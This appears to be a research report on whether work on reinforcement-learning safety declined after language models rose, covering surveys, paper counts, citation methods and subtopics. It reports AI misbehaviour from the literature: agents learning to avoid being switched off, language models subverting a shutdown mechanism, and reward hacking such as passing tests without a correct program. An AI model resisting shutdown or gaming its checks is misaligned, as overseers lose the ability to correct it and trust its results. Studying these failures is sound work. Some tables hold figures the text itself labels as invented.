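In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) described a "steep rise" over the previous half-decade in work on safe learning for real robots, from both control and RL researchers. They reported that the safe-RL literature had grown from tens of publications to more than a thousand since its last major review in 2015. This is the best figure for the scale of the whole field, but it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate and uses a looser definition of safe RL than the one Krasowski and colleagues applied. Even so, the field was large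 and growing quickly in the years when RL safety was supposedly at its height, and it was still growing a year after GPT-3.

Surveys have continued to appear since then. Gu and colleagues' survey, published in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in September 2024, sorts two decades of research by method and open question. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) cites applications including sepsis treatment and traffic-light timing. None of these surveys is known for a yearly chart of publications, and their continued appearance is weak evidence of growth, since people also review fields that have stopped growing.

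The most recent dated count covers a related subject, testing RL systems for faults. *Testing reinforcement learning systems* (2026) reports that publications peaked in 2023 and 2024, which together account for 57% of the papers reviewed. The review appeared in January 2026 and is unlikely to have covered all of 2025, so the peak may only reflect the last two complete years. Still, more than half of the reviewed papers date from after the release of ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people stopped caring whether RL agents behave as intended.

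A wider count gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety* maps AI safety publications in Scopus from 1995 to June 2025 and names reinforcement learning as one of the technical clusters. Since 81.58% of those publications come from the last five years, the cluster probably doesn't consist only of papers from 2016 to 2019. It could still have shrunk within those five years, and it may include papers on training language models.

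### Ten years of learning-based control

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews the sessions on learning that Schoellig, Müller and two co-authors organise at the Conference on Decision and Control (CDC), a leading meeting of control engineers. The sessions began in 2016 and by 2025 had hosted 182 papers from more than 100 institutions.

Schoellig and colleagues used a language model to choose 25 phrases typical of the field from the papers, so that they could follow topics over time. A program then searched each title and abstract for these phrases, and the researchers merged related ones by hand. Deep RL was one of the recurring themes of the decade, alongside neural networks and Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches a margin of error to each prediction. Authors typically combined these methods with control tools such as barrier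 functions. Schoellig and colleagues also describe a growing use of flexible learning methods, with a continued emphasis on guarantees.

This evidence is useful for assessing the decline claim because RL at CDC almost always means RL for physical systems rather than language-model training.

The sessions can't show growth in the number of papers because the organisers set that number. Thirty sessions in ten years works out to three sessions and about 18 papers a year, whether the field is growing or shrinking. Only the mix of topics can change, and 18 papers is a small sample. If three of them mentioned RL one year, the share would be 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 41%. The researchers also counted "reinforcement learning", "deep reinforcement learning" and "safe reinforcement learning" together, so their results can't separate work on safety from the rest. The organisers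 also choose whom to invite, and their preferences may have changed.

Schoellig and colleagues therefore also looked at complete conference programmes. Using DBLP, a public index of computer-science publications, they charted the percentage of papers with "learning" in the title at CDC, the American Control Conference and the European Control Conference from 2010 to 2025, and they report that learning-based methods became more common. However, the title search also includes papers on iterative learning control, an older technique for improving a repeated movement that has little to do with RL. These papers are unlikely to explain a recent rise, but they inflate the percentages for the early years and so make the growth of machine learning look slower than it was.

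Control engineering as a whole thus took up learning in the same years that RL agents supposedly went out of fashion. The inference that safe RL grew too is fairly strong, since control engineers rarely publish a learning method without asking whether the system stays stable and within its limits. Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees that each method offers in their overview, and the entry for RL that learns without a model of the system is "none intrinsic", so an engineer who wants to present such a method at CDC has a reason to write a safety paper.

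### Papers since ChatGPT and the newer conferences

Nobody seems to have published yearly counts of safe-RL papers at the robotics conferences, the Learning for Dynamics and Control Conference (L4DC), the Reinforcement Learning Conference (RLC) or safe-RL workshops, but the reference lists of recent work show that such papers still appear. The examples below come from Schoellig and colleagues, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

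| Year | Where it appeared | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ICML | *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, datasets and benchmarks | *Safety Gymnasium* |
| 2024 | ICLR | *SafeDreamer* |
| 2024 | L4DC | *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems* |
| 2024 | *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* | *Safety Filtering While Training* |
| 2025 | ICLR | *ActSafe* |
| 2026 | ICLR | *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* |
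| 2026 | RLC | *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters* |

Eight papers picked from bibliographies can't establish a trend, but they do rule out the strongest version of the claim, that research on safe exploration ended when language models became dominant. Five of the eight appeared at the large machine-learning conferences, so the research hasn't moved entirely to control engineering either.

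RLC complicates any longer time series because it first met in 2024. A researcher who once sent safe-RL papers to NeurIPS may now send some of them to RLC. A count limited to the older conferences would record that shift as a decline, while a count that adds RLC would gain a new source of papers in the disputed years. Plotting the older venues alone and then all venues together gets around this, because if both lines rise, the new conference can't be the cause.

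A better series for control and robotics could be built quickly from DBLP, which lists the titles for many of the relevant venues. Schoellig and colleagues have shown that it covers three control conferences back to 2010. Someone could search the same records for titles that contain "reinforcement" and a word beginning with "safe", "constrain", "shield", "barrier" or "Lyapunov". A title search would miss many papers, so recall would need checking in early and late years. But the series would use one method from 2016 to 2025, which none of the existing surveys does.

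### AI safety or control engineering

This work bears on the decline claim only if it counts as AI safety. Gu and colleagues call the safety of RL one of the critical problems in AI safety, citing *Concrete Problems*, but also note that safe control has a long history. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh write that research on keeping agents within constraints directly mirrors the principles of control theory, and argue from this that AI safety extends the older engineering of safe aircraft and power stations. On their view, a control engineering paper on a cautious drone would therefore count as AI safety.

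Riedel and Deibel's motive rule gives the opposite answer. Of the 47 papers that Krasowski and colleagues found, 33 deal with aerial vehicles, driving or power systems, and people would almost certainly have written those without considering transformative AI. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* had support from a Swiss national research centre for automation, which would naturally fund control engineering but is unlikely to fund work on runaway AI.

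Funding and venue don't determine how useful a paper is, though. A more substantial objection is that these methods assume away the hardest part of the problem. In the gridworld with the box, the designers mistakenly left the box out of the reward. A cost function or a shield protects the box only if someone remembers to include it, and a designer who forgot it once can forget it again. The same is true of the off-switch. Constrained RL makes an agent respect limits that people can state, but many who worry about advanced AI are most afraid of harms that nobody has thought to rule out.

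The objection is good, but it doesn't apply to the whole field. The definitions that Gu and colleagues collect include one from Moldovan and Abbeel, which calls an agent safe if it can return to each state it visits from any other state it visits. That standard would forbid an agent from pushing the box into a corner, because it could not move the box back, and the designer would not have to mention boxes. Krasowski and colleagues cite reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation as reasons not to rely on a reward function alone to keep an agent safe. Control engineers evidently read some of the alignment literature, and a few people write both kinds of paper. Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang, for example, worked on both the long survey *AI Alignment* and Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark for constrained RL.

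The choice of which papers to count changes the trend as well as the total. Counting every paper on making RL agents safe gives the last column of the table of 47 papers, which rises from 5 in 2021 to 17 in 2022. If the "general methods" papers are roughly the ones that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's rule against narrow applications would keep, the count is four in both years, with no growth. A strict rule based on motive would keep almost none of the 47, too few to show a rise or a fall.

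The effect on the total is even larger. There are about a thousand safe-RL publications, compared with 160 papers that meet Silva's narrow definition for 2020 to 2022. The two counts cover different venues and periods, but the first is so much larger that including even a fraction of the safe-RL papers would change what "AI safety research" mostly consisted of in those years.

The engineering papers should count towards the broad question of whether people stopped trying to make RL agents safe, and they point to growth up to at least 2022 and continued activity since. They are much less relevant to Byrnes's concern about agents that pursue goals nobody intended, because a proof that a drone will stay a metre from a wall assumes that the wall's location is already known.

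## What happened to reward learning, reward hacking, side effects and shutdown research

Outside control engineering, most RL safety research dealt with goals and limits that designers couldn't state in advance. It covered reward learning, reward hacking, side effects, shutdown, adversarial policies and goal misgeneralisation. Work on each could have continued with RL agents, moved to language models, or largely stopped. Nobody seems to have counted papers on any of the six year by year from 2016 to 2025, so the evidence consists of partial counts and the publication dates of individual papers. A few such dates can show that work on a subject continued, but not whether it grew or shrank.

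### Reward learning

A designer who can't write a formula for good behaviour may still recognise it. Christiano and colleagues used such judgments as a source of reward in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short clips of an agent and picked the better one. A neural network called a reward model then learned to give each clip a score *r*, so that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B was

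*P*(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. The agent trained by RL on these scores while people kept comparing new clips.

The formula works just as well when A and B are paragraphs of text, which helps explain why the method spread so easily. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) traces this spread from simple robotics and Atari games in 2017 to text summaries in 2020 and the wide range of tasks InstructGPT handled in 2022.

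Researchers began adapting the method to language models well before ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the technique, dates much of the early work to between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. According to the book, people at first often called the technique reinforcement learning from human *preferences*. A search for "human feedback" would therefore miss some early papers and exaggerate the later growth.

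"Reward model" is no better as a search term. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) limits its citation analysis to the previous five years because the current kind of reward model became popular only in that period and most older search results were irrelevant.

The evidence on reward learning for robots and simulated agents is much thinner after 2020, where the count by Toner and Acharya ends.

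McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, provide a later but less direct series. They searched Scopus for papers published up to November 2023 on getting AI systems to act in line with human values. After screening 734 results and following up references, they had 172 papers. Publication picked up around 2015 and generally increased after that, though they give the yearly numbers only in a chart. Their collection includes a good deal of ethical theory and leaves out papers that don't try to define value alignment, so a robotics paper that only covers learning a reward from demonstrations would probably not be in it.

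Individual papers show that work with agents continued. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) tested an agent in four simulated domains, where it learned from several kinds of human feedback to avoid doing damage. In June 2025, the newsletter *AI Safety Papers* (Dotiwalla, 2025) listed a paper on solving assistance games at scale. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows, so the machine must infer it from the person's actions.

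Reward learning therefore carried over to language models and also continued with agents. The carryover to language models is well documented, but the amount of work with agents is unknown.

### Counting with and without language models

Whether RLHF for language models counts as RL safety matters more for these topics than for any others in this report. The closest available data come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a LessWrong post that used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to mid-2026. It found 2,328 safety papers, of which 457 were about "alignment training". Excluding those would reduce the total by about 20%.

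The post doesn't count RLHF separately. Its alignment training category probably also includes methods such as direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model or RL. The post gives only a total for this category, but readers could get yearly figures from its website's charts or its public data. Those figures still wouldn't settle the question, because the post's definition of safety centres on frontier systems and misalignment, and so probably excludes most work on RL agents.

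In the table below, the numbers of accepted papers come from the LessWrong post, but the numbers of papers on RL agents are invented. The alignment-training figures are based on the assumptions that this category made up 20% of the post's safety papers every year and that all of those papers were on RLHF.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers (real) | 2,701 | 4,998 | 12,249 |
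| Safety papers on RL agents (invented) | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Alignment training for language models (estimated) | 2 | 9 | 146 |
| Share of accepted papers, agents only | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Share of accepted papers, both together | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

If papers on language models are excluded, the number of RL safety papers grows by half, but their share falls by two-thirds. If they are included, the number grows almost fivefold and the share ends slightly higher than it began. Accurate counts can therefore support a report of steep relative decline or one that RL safety has never been bigger, depending on which papers are included and whether the measure is number or share.

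The combined share also dips in 2022 before recovering. A study that stopped that year would have found a decline under either rule.

### The return of reinforcement learning through language models

Khanbayov and Kurban suspect that language models caused the faster growth of RL research in 2024 and 2025. They also suggest that topics within RL were replacing one another.

More direct evidence comes from Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Espresso*, who analysed 13,388 papers from Hugging Face Daily Papers, a feed where users vote for notable preprints. RL became the leading topic in mid-2025. Du and colleagues attribute this to two techniques for teaching language models to reason:

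- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** replaces human judgments with an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct or a program passes its tests.
- **Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)** has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average.

In mid-2024, about 25% of the feed's RL papers mentioned RLHF. By early 2025, GRPO had largely displaced it and appeared in about 65% of the RL papers. A search for "RLHF" alone would therefore have shown research on RL for language models declining while the use of RL was growing rapidly.

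The feed contains only 2–3% of arXiv preprints, and its voters are probably more interested in language models than most RL researchers are. Even so, the 65% can serve as a stress test. If 65% of the 1,202 RL papers at the five large conferences in 2025 had been about language models, roughly 420 would have been about other topics. That is about three times the 138 RL papers of 2017, but only 2.1% of all papers at the conferences, whereas RL papers made up 5.6% in 2017.

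Most of this new research is about making models more capable, so it shouldn't count as RL safety under any of the three rules. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for training models when human labels are scarce, the great majority of them from 2025. Some methods reward a model for putting its answer in the right format or for the length of its response. Others have it answer a question many times and reward the most common answer.

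These rewards are easy to collect, but they are proxies for what the designers want. For example, a model rewarded for agreeing with itself would get the maximum reward if it always gave the same wrong answer. RL's return has therefore created many new opportunities for reward hacking.

### Reward hacking

Early research on reward hacking used game-playing agents, simulated robots and theory. Everitt and Hutter published their wireheading paper in 2016, and Popov and colleagues described their brick-flipping agent in 2017.

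RLHF introduced a version of reward hacking for language models. A reward model only approximates human judgment, and the approximation is worst for answers unlike those it learned from. As training pushes the language model towards higher scores, it can start producing answers that the reward model scores too highly, so that scores keep rising while people like the answers less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists this problem, reward model over-optimisation, among the subjects that early papers established as important for the field.

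Reward hacking can still occur when automatic checks replace the reward model. A model that is rewarded when its program passes the tests can write a correct program or find a way to pass the tests without one. This is much closer to the Lego case than to a chatbot that flatters its users, because the reward again comes from a simple measurement that the designer chose.

Papers on reward hacking were appearing steadily by 2025. Three successive issues of Dotiwalla's newsletter, from late May to mid-June, each listed at least one. In November, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic released *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. "Production" here means the training a company uses for its actual products. Reward hacking had mainly been a problem for researchers with simulated robots in 2017, but by 2025 it affected commercial systems.

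Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of papers on reward hacking. Searching titles and abstracts for "reward hacking" would be fairly precise because the phrase is distinctive, but it would exaggerate the growth by missing early papers that used other terms, such as "wireheading" and "specification gaming". The available papers indicate that research on reward hacking carried over to language models, but they provide little evidence of how many people still study it in other RL agents.

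### Side effects

An agent causes a side effect when it disrupts something that its reward doesn't cover, like the box in the gridworld. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues first posted in 2018, penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach. Turner and colleagues generalised the idea in attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals.

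*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the subject, sets out the calculation. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most reward the agent could still earn on side goal *i* after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The impact of the action is then

Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| ÷ Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|,

where both sums run over all the side goals. The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus λ times the impact.

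In the box example, the quick route earned 45 points and the careful route 43. Suppose there are three side goals, each to have the box in a different place and worth 10 points if the agent does nothing. Pushing the box into the corner leaves one goal at 10 and reduces the other two to 0, so the impact is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. The careful push leaves them at 10, 9 and 9, for an impact of 0.07. With λ at 10, the quick route scores 38.3 and the careful route 42.3, so the agent takes the careful one. The designer doesn't have to know that the box matters, but some of the side goals must depend on the box.

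The same penalty is relevant to shutdown and power. An agent that gains control of more resources can suddenly pursue many goals better than before, which also counts as impact. *Low impact agency* notes that preserving attainability therefore gives an agent an incentive not to accumulate power.

Saisubramanian and colleagues used a different method. According to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), their agent puts its assigned task first, then reduces side effects as far as it can without giving up more than a fixed amount of performance, called the "slack". In the box example, a slack of two points would allow the careful route.

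Papers on side effects have appeared in every year from 2018 to 2026. Those since 2020 include:

- Turner and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, who applied AUP beyond small gridworlds. They warned that it could lower performance on the main task, which would tempt developers to cut corners.
- *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), which gives the agent extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks later.
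- *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), which noted that researchers had so far studied only one agent at a time.
- *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), on the difficulty of choosing what to compare an action with, how to measure the difference, and how large to make λ.
- *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), which treats the problem as one of delay. An agent that will learn its true goal only later should keep its options open until then.
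- *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (2023), on side effects that depend on a sequence of actions.
- *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024), which took up the question of several agents. Each agent does its own job without knowing what their actions will do in combination, and a supervising program penalises those that contribute to the damage.
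- *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), which compares each action with doing nothing, as Krakovna and Turner had done, but penalises only changes for the worse.
- *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which extends AUP by adjusting λ as the agent runs, so that it can guarantee a limit on how often violations occur.

This list comes from searches and bibliographies, so it can't be used to infer a trend. One prolific group can also make a small subject look larger. For example, *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* cites five papers on negative side effects with Zilberstein as the last author. But the list does show that work continued after language models arrived.

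It is harder to say how much of the later work comes from concern about advanced AI. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* cites the prospect of human-level AI as a reason for the research, so it would pass Riedel and Deibel's motive rule, but a paper on several robots getting in one another's way might not.

A little of the work has also reached language models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents whose favours for one another harm an absent team. Its experiments began with a side-effect penalty from earlier research, which reduced the harm, but partly by making the agents less willing to help. Telling the agents which of their changes had later broken something worked better. The rate of harmful favours fell from 43.9% to 20.7%, while the measure of how readily agents granted favours rose from 77.5% to 87%.

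*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* raises the more basic objection that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's *own* options. An agent that closed a road it never used might incur almost no penalty, however many people needed it. The objection doesn't apply to methods that learn from people what counts as harm, such as Saisubramanian's.

### Shutdown

An agent that maximises reward may learn to avoid being switched off, as in the gridworld with the disabling button. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examined which learning algorithms have this problem. Some algorithms estimate an action's value partly from what the agent actually did next, so if people keep interrupting the agent in a certain place, it learns to avoid that place. The paper showed that Q-learning is already safe in this sense because it uses the best action the agent could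 take next, which interruptions don't affect. It also showed that Sarsa, another common algorithm, needs only a small change to be safe.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, started from the agent's uncertainty about what people want. For example, a robot might think an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and that the owner knows which.

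| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Lets the owner decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The robot does best by leaving the off-switch to the owner, as long as it is unsure what the action is worth. If it became certain that the action was worth 10 points, it would gain nothing by asking. This also depends on the owner making the right decision.

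Researchers often discuss shutdown under the name corrigibility, meaning a system's openness to correction. McKinlay and colleagues found it among the main risks that motivated the value-alignment papers they reviewed, and an issue of Dotiwalla's newsletter from June 2025 lists a paper on it. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes corrigibility and wireheading among its example topics. This shows that the terms were still in use, but not how much people wrote about them.

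Two other papers show that experiments continued. Thornley and colleagues' *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024) trained RL agents in gridworlds with a reward meant to make them neutral about how long they run. Schlatter and colleagues' *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) found that several language models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism while completing a simple task.

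These papers are too few to reveal a trend. The LessWrong count of conference papers doesn't help either, because it has no category for shutdown. Its nearest categories are "control", with nine papers in eight years, and "scheming and deception", with 34. The evidence supports only the conclusion that some work continued with RL agents and some carried over to language models.

### Adversarial policies and goal misgeneralisation

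An adversarial policy is a way of acting that is trained to make another agent fail. Gleave and colleagues introduced the idea in *Adversarial Policies* (2020), using simulated humanoid robots that played simple sports. Their attackers often won without playing well. For example, a goalkeeper could fall over in a way that confused the kicker and kept it from shooting properly. Wang and colleagues' *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) found an attack on a Go program strong enough to defeat any human.

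The second paper appeared after ChatGPT, so research on attacks against RL agents did not end when language models arrived. Two papers can't show a trend, though, and the conference studies don't separate these attacks from other kinds. The closest equivalent for language models is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful output. The count in the LessWrong post includes 286 papers on red-teaming, and Silva links its growth to the deployment of chat models. Red-teamers usually write prompts instead of acting in a shared environment, so it is debatable whether red-teaming continues the older research or only resembles it.

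The standard example of goal misgeneralisation comes from Langosco and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which an agent ignored a coin that had been moved. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent whose goal was the coin would have behaved the same way, and earned the same reward, as one whose goal was the end of the level. Further training on those levels could not have distinguished them. Goal misgeneralisation differs from reward hacking, in which the reward itself is wrong.

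This research became prominent under that name only in 2022, two years after GPT-3, so it can't have peaked between 2016 and 2020. A study that includes it will find one part of RL safety growing from almost nothing. Later work includes the long survey by Ji and colleagues, which applies the idea to language models, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, which includes a test of whether a policy's goal transfers to new situations along with its abilities. No yearly count seems to exist for this subject either.

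### Whether the newer papers use the older work

Some recent papers clearly build on earlier RL safety research. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* extends attainable utility preservation (AUP) and cites *Concrete Problems*, *AI Safety Gridworlds* and early papers on corrigibility. Safe RLHF, a method by Dai and colleagues, trains a language model with a reward for helpfulness and a separate cost for harm. It balances the two with the Lagrangian method from constrained RL.

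But these examples overstate the connection, because a search for "side effects" or "attainable utility" finds papers by researchers who know those terms, and who are the most likely to have read the earlier papers. Someone who stops a coding model from tampering with its tests might never have heard of wireheading, and such a search would miss their paper.

A fairer check would select papers by the problem they study instead of the words they use. It could take a random sample of 2025 papers on the safety of RL-trained language models and search each bibliography for any of a fixed set of works from before 2020. A hundred papers would be enough, but nobody seems to have done this. Until someone does, it is safer to say that the problems carried over to language models than that the research community did.

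None of the six subtopics clearly belongs in the "largely stopped" category. But the evidence on shutdown and adversarial policies is so sparse that a large fall in the number of papers could easily have gone unnoticed.

| Subtopic | Outcome | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning | Carried over to language models; also continued with agents | Strong for the move; weak for the amount of work with agents after 2020 |
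| Reward hacking | Carried over to language models | Moderate for the move; no yearly count |
| Side effects | Continued with agents; a few uses with language models | Strong that work continued; no trend can be inferred |
| Shutdown | Some work continued with agents; some carried over to language models | Weak; only a handful of papers |
| Adversarial policies | Continued with agents until at least 2023; red-teaming is a possible successor | Weak; only a handful of papers |
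| Goal misgeneralisation | Became prominent in 2022; continued with agents and carried over to language models | Moderate for the starting date; weak for the amount of work since |

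## What citation counts add

Citations can show whether researchers still use old work on RL agents, which a count of new papers can't. A method from 2017 may keep appearing in experiments long after people stop proposing alternatives to it. Byrnes's complaint that people forgot about RL agents is partly a claim about whether they still use that work, so citations seem a natural way to test it.

Five works from the early agenda make a reasonable set to follow: *Concrete Problems*, *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the Safety Gym paper, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), and the 2017 paper on human preferences by Christiano and colleagues. Nobody seems to have published yearly citation counts for them covering 2016 to 2025. Anyone can look up raw counts in databases such as OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, but the gaps in these databases are large enough to create or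 hide a trend.

Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (March 2026) ranks the paper by Christiano and colleagues 15th among the most influential NeurIPS 2017 papers, based on citations in research papers and patents. The paper has clearly been used a lot, but its rank would be the same whether most of the citations came from robotics researchers before 2021 or from chatbot developers after 2023.

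### Why a rising curve can hide a decline

A paper's citation total can only go up. Suppose a paper receives 20, 60, 100, 60 and 20 citations in five successive years. Its running total is 20, 80, 180, 240 and then 260, so it still rises in the last year, when annual citations are 80% below their peak. Measuring a trend therefore requires citations per year.

Yearly citations also tend to rise when the literature grows, because more papers can cite each work. The usual correction is to divide the citations a work receives in a year by the number of papers published that year. The table below combines two invented citation series with the real numbers of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, taken from the LessWrong count.

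| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers (real) | 2,701 | 4,998 | 12,249 |
| Citations to work A (invented) | 100 | 150 | 300 |
| Work A, per 1,000 accepted papers | 37 | 30 | 24 |
| Citations to work B (invented) | 100 | 185 | 454 |
| Work B, per 1,000 accepted papers | 37 | 37 | 37 |

Citations to work A triple, but its citation rate falls by about a third. Work B needs more than four times as many citations in 2025 as in 2019 to keep its rate level. Anyone who plotted the raw counts for either work would probably conclude that interest in it was growing quickly.

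The correction depends on the denominator. Between 2017 and 2022, the number of papers at these three conferences grew about 3.8-fold, while AI research as a whole somewhat more than doubled, according to ETO. If a work's yearly citations tripled over that period, they grew more slowly than the conferences but probably faster than AI research as a whole. *Concrete Problems* is cited in many fields, so AI research as a whole is the more sensible denominator for it. For *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the number of RL papers would be better than either.

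Most papers eventually receive fewer citations as newer work replaces them, so a falling citation rate for a 2016 paper isn't by itself a sign that its field is declining. A fairer test would compare *Constrained Policy Optimization* with non-safety RL papers from the same conference, ICML 2017. If citations to both fell at the same pace, safety research did no worse than the rest of RL. ETO similarly adjusts for age by defining top-cited safety articles as the most-cited 10% from each publication year.

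ETO also reports that the average AI safety article had 33 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. Age is unlikely to explain the gap, because safety research was growing faster than AI research overall, so its articles were probably newer on average and had less time to collect citations. But a few heavily cited articles can raise an average a lot, and under ETO's broad definition of safety, most of those articles may have nothing to do with RL.

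### Citations that mean little

Many citations are ceremonial, in that the author mentions a well-known work in the introduction and never returns to it. *MasterSet* (Ratul, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is in machine learning by counting how often each of more than 150,000 papers from 15 conferences and journals mentioned each work it cited. The papers mentioned 69.2% of cited works exactly once and only 15.9% three times or more.

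Ratul and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each citing paper made substantive use of the work it cited. A citation passed if the citing paper compared its method against the cited work, took a benchmark or dataset from it, or built directly on a task or method it defined. About one citation in four passed.

That fraction is a rough estimate. Six researchers helped label 510 citations by hand, and they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model matched the human labels 81.6% of the time, but if a quarter of the sample passed, a program that always answered "no" would have matched them 75% of the time.

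The fraction should also differ a lot among the five works. *Constrained Policy Optimization* offers an algorithm that later researchers can try to beat, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* and the Safety Gym paper offer environments for experiments. A paper that cites one of these three in its results section has probably used it. *Concrete Problems* offers neither an algorithm nor a benchmark, so a larger share of its citations are likely to be one-line acknowledgements.

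A paper can also make serious use of *Concrete Problems* without being RL research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the original list of problems as a "commonly cited taxonomy". It matches three of them with real-world cases that fit their definitions, then identifies which parts of those cases the existing frameworks neglect. Almost any test for ceremonial citation would classify this use as substantive, but the paper is a critique of how people frame safety and involves no agent training.

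The most useful number for testing the claim of decline would be how many papers each year test a new method against *Constrained Policy Optimization* or run experiments in Safety Gym. This count could fall even if research on the subject did not. Researchers who move to Safety Gymnasium, the 2023 benchmark, may stop using Safety Gym without changing subject, so it would be safer to count both. Ideas can also become so familiar that authors stop citing their source. An author who uses RLHF today might cite the InstructGPT paper instead of the original work, or cite nothing.

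Reviewers also influence citations. *Recommending Missed Citations Identified by Reviewers* examined 21,598 conference submissions and found that reviewers had recommended missing references for about 35% of them. If language-model researchers have taken over reviewing safety papers, authors may now get fewer reminders to cite work on RL agents. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would lower citation counts even if authors knew the old work as well as before.

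### Who cites the human-preferences paper

Christiano and colleagues' paper is the best test of whether a work can gain citations while its original field stops using it. Both RL researchers and chatbot developers have reason to cite it, and the two groups have grown at very different rates.

In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, the number of papers with a language-model keyword grew at least 11-fold between 2022 and 2025. If the same fraction of those papers cited Christiano and colleagues each year, citations from this group would have grown by the same factor without the paper becoming any more important to this group. An eightfold rise would mean that a smaller fraction of language-model papers cited it.

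Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of who cites the paper. The invented figures below show why one is needed.

| Papers citing Christiano and colleagues (invented) | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| About RL agents | 90 | 60 |
| About language models | 10 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 960 |

Total citations grow almost tenfold, while the number of papers about RL agents falls by a third. Relative to all papers accepted at the three large conferences, citations from RL-agent work fall by 85%. A doubling of citations from RL researchers could also be invisible in the total, because citations from language-model work grew so much.

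The basic tool for separating the two groups is OpenAlex's "cites" filter, which retrieves the works that cite a given paper. Users can then group these works by their recorded properties. Topic is the obvious property to use, but OpenAlex assigns topics automatically from a work's title, abstract, source and references, and treats the highest-scoring one as the main topic. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, describe an article about regulating animal cruelty in China whose classification includes nothing about law. A paper on training a language model with RL also has two subjects and could be classified under either one.

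Reading the citing papers would be more reliable, but a simple random sample wouldn't be enough. Of the 960 invented papers from 2025, about 6% concern RL agents, so a sample of 100 would contain about six. The 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 20 to 120 papers in the full set, which is consistent with either a steep fall or a rise from the 90 papers of 2019. A better method would be to set aside every paper with "language model" in its title or abstract, check a sample of those for any set aside by mistake, and read all the rest.

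Missing abstracts make this harder. Borrego and Urbano report that 40% of the records in OpenAlex's standard collection have none. They also cite a study that found that several large publishers, including the IEEE, deposited no abstracts in 2023 and 2024 with Crossref, a registry that supplies much of OpenAlex's data. The IEEE publishes much of the research on robotics and control, so an automatic classifier that relies on abstracts would have the least information about the papers most likely to use reward learning with physical agents.

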